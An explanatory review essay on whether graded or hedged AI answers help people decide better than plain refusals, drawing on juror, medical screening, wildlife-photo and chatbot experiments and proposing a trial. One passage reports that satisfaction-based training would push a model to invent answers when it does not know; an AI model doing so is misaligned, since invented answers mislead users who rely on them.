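No published experiment appears to have given some people graded answers and others plain refusals, then compared the quality of their decisions. Researchers have studied hedged answers, refusals, and AI systems that hand a decision back to a person, but the nearest evidence is mixed. People follow fewer wrong answers when a chatbot expresses uncertainty, but in one experiment they did worse when they saw an uncertain system's guess than when they were told only that the system was uncertain.

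### How readers take professional labels

*Communicating Forensic Findings* (Koch, 2025) summarizes a workshop where the statistician Hal Stern compared reporting forensic conclusions in categories with reporting them in numbers. Courts easily understand categories such as "identification" or "inconclusive", but learn little from them about how uncertain the examiner is. A likelihood ratio expresses that uncertainty better, but people find it hard to interpret.

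Phrases such as "weak support" are meant as a compromise, but they can backfire. In a 2013 study in *Law and Human Behavior*, Martire and colleagues gave 494 people a summary of a theft trial in which an expert's evidence supported guilt weakly, moderately or strongly. People who read the weak evidence tended to become less sure of guilt, although any evidence for guilt should make a juror at least slightly more sure. This "weak evidence effect" was strongest when the expert used words instead of numbers. In a second experiment, the effect appeared again for weak evidence of guilt but not for weak evidence of innocence.

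One explanation is that jurors expect strong evidence from a prosecution expert, so they treat modest support as a failure to find it. In the Beretta cartridge cases, "some agreement" should raise a 50% suspicion to 76%, but a juror who reacted like Martire's participants might lower it instead.

Other labels indicate a lack of evidence. The US Preventive Services Task Force, a panel that grades screening tests and other preventive care, issues an "I statement" when the evidence is insufficient to weigh benefits against harms. A D grade advises against a service. The panel tells doctors that patients who are offered an "I" service should understand the uncertainty. However, US law requires most private insurers to cover services graded A or B without charge to the patient, but not services graded D or I. A patient can therefore face the same bill for an "I" service as for a "D" service, even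 if the doctor reads the label correctly.

The International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC) puts a substance in Group 3 if it is "not classifiable as to its carcinogenicity to humans", and warns that this is not a finding of safety. IARC evidently expects some readers to take it as one, but the warning isn't evidence of how many do. The category can also confuse readers because it mixes evidence of no effect with a lack of evidence. When IARC moved coffee to Group 3 in 2016, it had evidence that coffee does not cause several types of cancer but too little evidence on more than 20 others, so reading the label as "safe" was justified for only some cancers.

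Radiologists at Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York had used dozens of expressions for how likely it was that a prostate cancer had spread beyond the gland, according to a 2014 paper by Wibmer and colleagues. To standardize their wording, they adopted a scale on which "consistent with" means a chance above 90%, "probable" about 75%, "possible" about 50%, "less likely" about 25% and "unlikely" below 10%. The scale does not include "cannot exclude". Five defined phrases are much easier to check against later results, but that doesn't establish that the surgeons who read them made better decisions.

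Chatbots have no such scale, and small changes in wording can matter a lot. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) measured how often people relied on an answer after different opening phrases.

| Opening phrase | Relied on the answer |
|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "While there is some uncertainty, I would guess" | 16% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I'm fairly sure it's" | 68% |
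| "I'm pretty certain it's" | 80% |
| "I'm completely sure it's" | 92% |

All the percentages are multiples of four, which suggests about 25 ratings for each phrase. The gap between "pretty sure" and "fairly sure" could therefore be chance, but the gap between 4% and 68% is too large to be. If a model puts "I'm not sure, maybe it's" before an answer with a 70% chance of being right, most people will treat it as a refusal and ignore the answer.

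### Doubt in the first person

The best experiment on hedged chatbot answers is *I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024), which asked 404 people eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions. Three groups saw answers from a fictional AI search engine that was right on four questions and wrong on four, and a fourth group had no AI. Everyone could search the web. For one group, half of the AI's answers began with a first-person phrase such as "I'm not sure, but it seems", and for another, half began with an impersonal phrase such as "It's not clear, but it seems".

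| Group | Gave the same answer as the AI | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| AI, no hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% |
| AI, "I'm not sure, but" | 74.8% | 72.8% |
| AI, "It's not clear, but" | 77.6% | 67.9% |
| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% |

First-person hedges raised accuracy by about nine percentage points. Impersonal hedges had a smaller effect, which could be due to chance. No group did better than the people without AI, who based 93% of their answers at least partly on their own web search. People who saw the AI's answers without hedges did so for 19% of theirs.

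The researchers assigned the hedges at random, so a hedged answer was no more likely to be wrong than a plain one, but the hedges still helped. The AI was right only half the time, and people were right about three quarters of the time without it, so anything that made them trust it less was likely to help.

Hedging could lower people's accuracy when the AI is more accurate. In the first-person group, a hedge lowered accuracy from 92.2% to 89.2% when the AI was right and raised it from 43.6% to 52.0% when the AI was wrong. If people always reacted like this, a hedge would help only when the hedged answers were right less than about 74% of the time. For the impersonal wording, the same calculation gives about 57%. These break-even points are rough because they come from small differences in an exploratory analysis. They suggest that the "probable answer, check first" category, which covers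 65% to 90%, could lower accuracy near the top of that range unless the label gives the probability that the answer is right.

The hedges also seem to have made people more skeptical of answers without a hedge. When the AI was wrong and did *not* hedge, people in the first-person group were right 43.6% of the time, compared with 33.0% for people who never saw a hedge. The two figures come from separate statistical models, so the comparison is approximate. If labels make users doubt a system's unlabeled answers too, a developer can't judge a label only by its effect on labeled answers. People in the first-person group were also less willing to use the system in future.

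A "check first" label is worth giving only if enough users check, and the worked example put the break-even point at two in seven, or about 29%. People in the first-person group said they had used their own web search for 34% of the hedged answers and 23% of the others. The figure for hedged answers is only just above the break-even point, and people may overstate how much they check. Participants with AI said they had read the linked sources for roughly two thirds of their answers, but they clicked on a link for only about one third.

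Kim and colleagues also asked people why the AI sounded unsure. Of the 186 people who had seen hedges, 102 thought the AI could not answer that particular question, for instance because it had found conflicting information. A few gave other reasons, such as avoiding liability or a rule against giving medical advice. They mistook an expression of doubt for a policy restriction, and stating the reason for the doubt could prevent that confusion.

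### Knowing that an answer is doubtful

People are poor judges of which chatbot answers to trust when the answers carry no hedge. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed 301 people answers and explanations from three older models and asked how likely each answer was to be right. When a right answer was paired with a wrong one, people rated the right one higher about 59% to 60% of the time, where chance is 50%. Ranking the answers by the models' internal confidence put the right one higher 75% to 78% of the time. Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

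The researchers then had the models write explanations that sounded unsure, somewhat sure or sure, regardless of the model's actual confidence. To estimate the effect of honest wording, they kept only the ratings where the wording matched the model's confidence. In those cases, people's ratings were closer to the truth and better separated right answers from wrong ones.

Their own answers did not improve, however. The multiple-choice questions were on specialist subjects, and participants had only their own knowledge and the model's response to go on. They chose the model's answer in 82% of cases. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model had been right on 39% of those questions. Knowing that an answer is doubtful didn't tell them which answer was right. A "probably benign" mammogram result comes with another scan, so the patient doesn't have to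 work out the answer.

Access to the web doesn't guarantee an improvement. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people eight medical questions with answers from GPT-4o mini, half of which were wrong. One group saw no uncertainty information, another saw a single uncertainty score for the whole answer, a third saw a diagram with a score for each step of the argument, and a fourth saw the doubtful words shaded in red.

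People who saw the shaded words agreed with the AI more often than people who saw no uncertainty. The diagram didn't change how often people agreed, but it made them less likely to search the web or look at the sources. A detailed display may make people think somebody has already checked the answer. None of the displays reliably improved accuracy. With about 48 people per group, the experiment could have missed a modest gain, and the uncertainty scores were sometimes low for wrong answers.

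This is a reason for developers to keep the label short and include the next step. "70% likely, check the dose on the package leaflet" gives the user something to do, whereas a chart of the model's reasoning mostly adds more output to read.

### Handing the case to a person

Some medical AI systems decide the clear cases and pass the rest to a doctor. They have performed well in tests on past data. In a 2022 paper in *The Lancet Digital Health*, Leibig and colleagues simulated such a system on past mammograms. The AI alone was less accurate than the average radiologist. When it decided only the cases it classified with high confidence, 63% of cases in one dataset, the combination found 2.6 percentage points more of the cancers than the radiologist alone, and its specificity was one percentage point higher. CoDoC, described by Google researchers in *Nature Medicine* in 2023, learns when to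 rely on an AI's reading and when to defer to a clinician. On past UK screening data, it cut false alarms by 25% without missing more cancers.

Both results combine the AI's decisions with readings that doctors had made before any AI was involved. This assumes that a doctor who knows the AI has deferred a case will read it the same way. Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, tested that assumption with wildlife photographs. An AI judged whether pictures from automatic cameras in the Serengeti contained an animal, and deferred to a person on the hardest 1%. The researchers showed 80 of the deferred pictures to each of 198 people, with one of four messages.

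| What people learned about the AI | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 58.4% |
| That it had deferred | 61.9% |
| Its prediction | about 56.5% |
| That it had deferred, and its prediction | about 59% |

(The last two figures are calculated from the averages in the paper.)

The second and fourth rows seem to be the closest anyone has come to comparing a plain abstention with a hedged answer. The plain abstention did better by about three points. The researchers think people looked harder when they knew a picture was difficult, but didn't measure how long people spent on each one.

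The prediction hurt people's accuracy because they and the AI found the same pictures hard. When the AI was right, people had mostly seen the animal anyway, so its prediction raised their accuracy by only 5.1 points. When it was wrong, they were already close to guessing, and the prediction lowered their accuracy by 8.7 points. Both figures compare showing only the prediction with showing no message.

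The researchers had chosen the 80 pictures so that the AI was right on exactly half. If the gains and losses stayed the same, showing its prediction would help once it was right more than about 63% of the time. It was right on 57.7% of all the pictures it deferred in testing, so showing its predictions for those would still have done slight harm. The illustrative scheme requires at least 65% before a system may offer a "probable" answer, and these numbers narrowly support that threshold. But the result comes from one task, and the message gave no probability, reason or next step, so it is a weak test of graded abstention. Bondi and colleagues doubt that the pattern will hold for other tasks or for experts.

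Even a plain notice that an AI has abstained can lead clinicians to undertreat. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) describes an experiment in which an AI made several predictions about each case and withheld some of them. Withholding reduced the harm that inaccurate predictions did to treatment decisions. But when clinicians were told that the AI had withheld a prediction, they missed more cases that needed treatment than they did without AI. They seem to have taken the withheld prediction as a reason not to treat, much as jurors take weak evidence of guilt as a sign of innocence.

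This is the opposite of what happened with the wildlife pictures, possibly because the clinicians saw a partly filled list, where a gap beside several positive predictions looks like a negative prediction. A person looking at a single picture with the message "AI model deferred" has no other predictions to compare it with. Clinicians who had used AI before did not show the effect, so training might prevent it. Replacing the gap with a clearer label, such as "not assessed", might also help.

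Two large screening studies have since tested AI on real patients. In Germany, Eisemann and colleagues followed 463,094 women for a 2025 paper in *Nature Medicine*. The AI marked many mammograms as normal and left the less certain ones unmarked. If a radiologist called a mammogram normal but the AI had rated it highly suspicious, the software prompted the radiologist to look again. Radiologists who used the AI found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it, and did not recall more women. But the radiologists chose when to use the AI, so the two groups of women may have differed.

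The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned more than 105,000 women to mammogram screening with or without AI. The AI gave each mammogram a score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. In the comparison group, two radiologists read every mammogram. In results published in 2025, radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without it, and they had 44% less reading to do with AI. The score resembles a professional category because each score leads to a fixed next step. The trial shows that such a system can work in a narrow task, but not whether a score works better than a plain "unsure", because no group's radiologists received that answer.

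### When people stop saying "I don't know"

An AI that always answers can also change whether people admit they don't know something. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) ran five experiments with 3,132 people, who were asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the color of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*, and could always decline to answer. The researchers chose questions that their AI nearly always got wrong, so that relying on it could not be a sensible shortcut.

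In Study 1b, people without AI declined 44% of the questions, while people who could ask for the AI's answer declined 3%. The other experiments had similar results, including Study 4, where the AI's answer appeared automatically. In the rows marked "paid", a right answer earned 10 cents, a wrong one lost 10 cents and declining cost nothing.

| Experiment | Declined, no AI | Declined, with AI | Right, no AI | Right, with AI |
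|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1a | 36% | 6% | | |
| Study 1b | 44% | 3% | | |
| Study 2 | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| Study 2, paid | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| Study 3 | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| Study 3, paid | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| Study 4 | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| Study 4, paid | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

People with AI gave more answers but fewer right ones, so some of them must have given up an answer they knew or could have worked out. They were also much more confident. In Study 2, average confidence without payment was 76 out of 100 for people with AI and 30 for the others.

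With a penalty of 1, it pays to answer only above 50% confidence, so both groups answered too often. Based on the shares in the table, people without AI lost about 1 cent per question on average and people with AI lost about 6 cents, while declining every question would have lost nothing. Payment made people with AI ask it less often and decline a little more, but they still declined far less than people without AI.

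These figures overstate what would happen with a good AI. The researchers deliberately used a weak model, and they report that leading models often got most of the questions right, though all the ones they tried failed on the hardest. Nobody knows how much less often people would say "I don't know" themselves if the AI were usually right, or how much that would matter.

The result does fit a series of experiments on "cognitive surrender" that Futurism describes in *Just Giving Up*. In one experiment, 359 participants followed the AI's advice 92.7% of the time when it was right and 79.8% when it was wrong.

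The AI never abstained in Marcoccia and colleagues' experiments. If a confident answer is what stops people from saying "I don't know", an AI that says it first might make it easier for them to do the same. A graded answer would be more likely than a refusal to stop them, because it still gives them a candidate answer. The researchers counted a tentative guess, such as "green?", as an answer, so the experiments can't show whether people passed on any doubt along with their answers.

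### What people like

Users may reject the kind of answer that helps them. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026), Nahar, Lee and colleagues had 599 people rate an AI's responses over 18 interactions. All five groups saw both correct and invented answers, and four also saw the AI refuse to answer for lack of knowledge. People were most satisfied with correct answers, then with invented ones, and least with refusals, even though they rated invented answers less accurate than correct ones. A developer who trains a model on satisfaction ratings like these will teach it to guess when it doesn't know the answer.

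Half of the groups that received refusals also got a reason, either that the system couldn't find enough information or that its information conflicted. Reasons made people more satisfied when refusals were rare but not when they were frequent. So a graded scheme may appeal less if the system often uses the uncertain categories. People judged the definite answers of a system that sometimes refused to be no more accurate than those of a system that never refused.

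The answers people find most satisfying can lead them to worse decisions. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), 210 people in five groups judged an AI's work on a shared task. People who saw hedged descriptions were among those who made the best decisions, but they rated the interaction among the least smooth. People who saw a generic description found the interaction smoothest and approved nearly everything. A developer who chose between these two versions by asking users which they preferred would probably pick the generic one, despite the worse decisions.

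Reactions to abstention also depend on how much people think they know. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) gave people a series of personal finance decisions. One group had an AI that advised every time, and the other had an AI that sometimes abstained, as it had said it would. People who considered themselves knowledgeable accepted more of the advice when the AI sometimes abstained, apparently because constantly weighing advice against their own view was tiring. Those who considered themselves less knowledgeable tended to accept less.

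The AI abstained at random and its advice was equally good in both groups, so the difference comes from how people react to abstention. This suggests that a financial adviser and a first-time investor may need different abstention settings. Less knowledgeable users would also gain most from a suggested next step, since they are less able to work out what to do after "I can't answer that".

### The trial that would settle it

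None of these experiments directly tests whether people act better on a graded answer than on a refusal, though such a test would not be hard to run. Kim and colleagues studied hedged answers but not refusals, Nahar and colleagues studied refusals but measured satisfaction rather than how well people acted, and the wildlife experiment compared a deferral with a bare guess.

Researchers could take 40 factual questions and fix one model's answers to them in advance, so that every participant's AI knows the same things. The model might be confident on 20 of the questions and right on 19 of those. On another 10 it would have a probable answer, with seven right. The last 10 would lack a detail that the participant can look up in a case file. The researchers would then assign people at random to five groups:

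1. The AI answers everything plainly.
2. It answers the 20 confident questions and says "I can't answer that" to the others.
3. It answers the same 20 and gives a graded response to the others, with a reason, a probability where it has one, and a next step.
4. It does the same as in group 3 but leaves out the next step.
5. There is no AI.

Participants would submit a final answer or decline, and could check any answer for a deduction from their score. Scoring would follow the worked "check first" example, with a wrong answer losing 3 points. The main result would be the difference in average score between groups 2 and 3. Comparing groups 3 and 4 would show whether the next step matters, as the multiple-choice experiments suggest it does. The scores should include the 20 plain answers, because hedges on other answers may make people doubt them.

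About 175 people per group would give an 80% chance of detecting a fairly small difference of 0.3 standard deviations. That makes 875 in total, about as many as took part in Study 4 of the film experiments. The researchers should then repeat the trial with five and with nine of the 10 probable answers right, since the experiments with hedges and with wildlife pictures both suggest that the benefit depends on how many are right.

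Participants in an online trial have little to lose and no time to learn what the labels mean. A company with a programming assistant could run a longer trial on its own users, assigning the labels at random for a month and then comparing how much of the code passed its tests and how long each task took.
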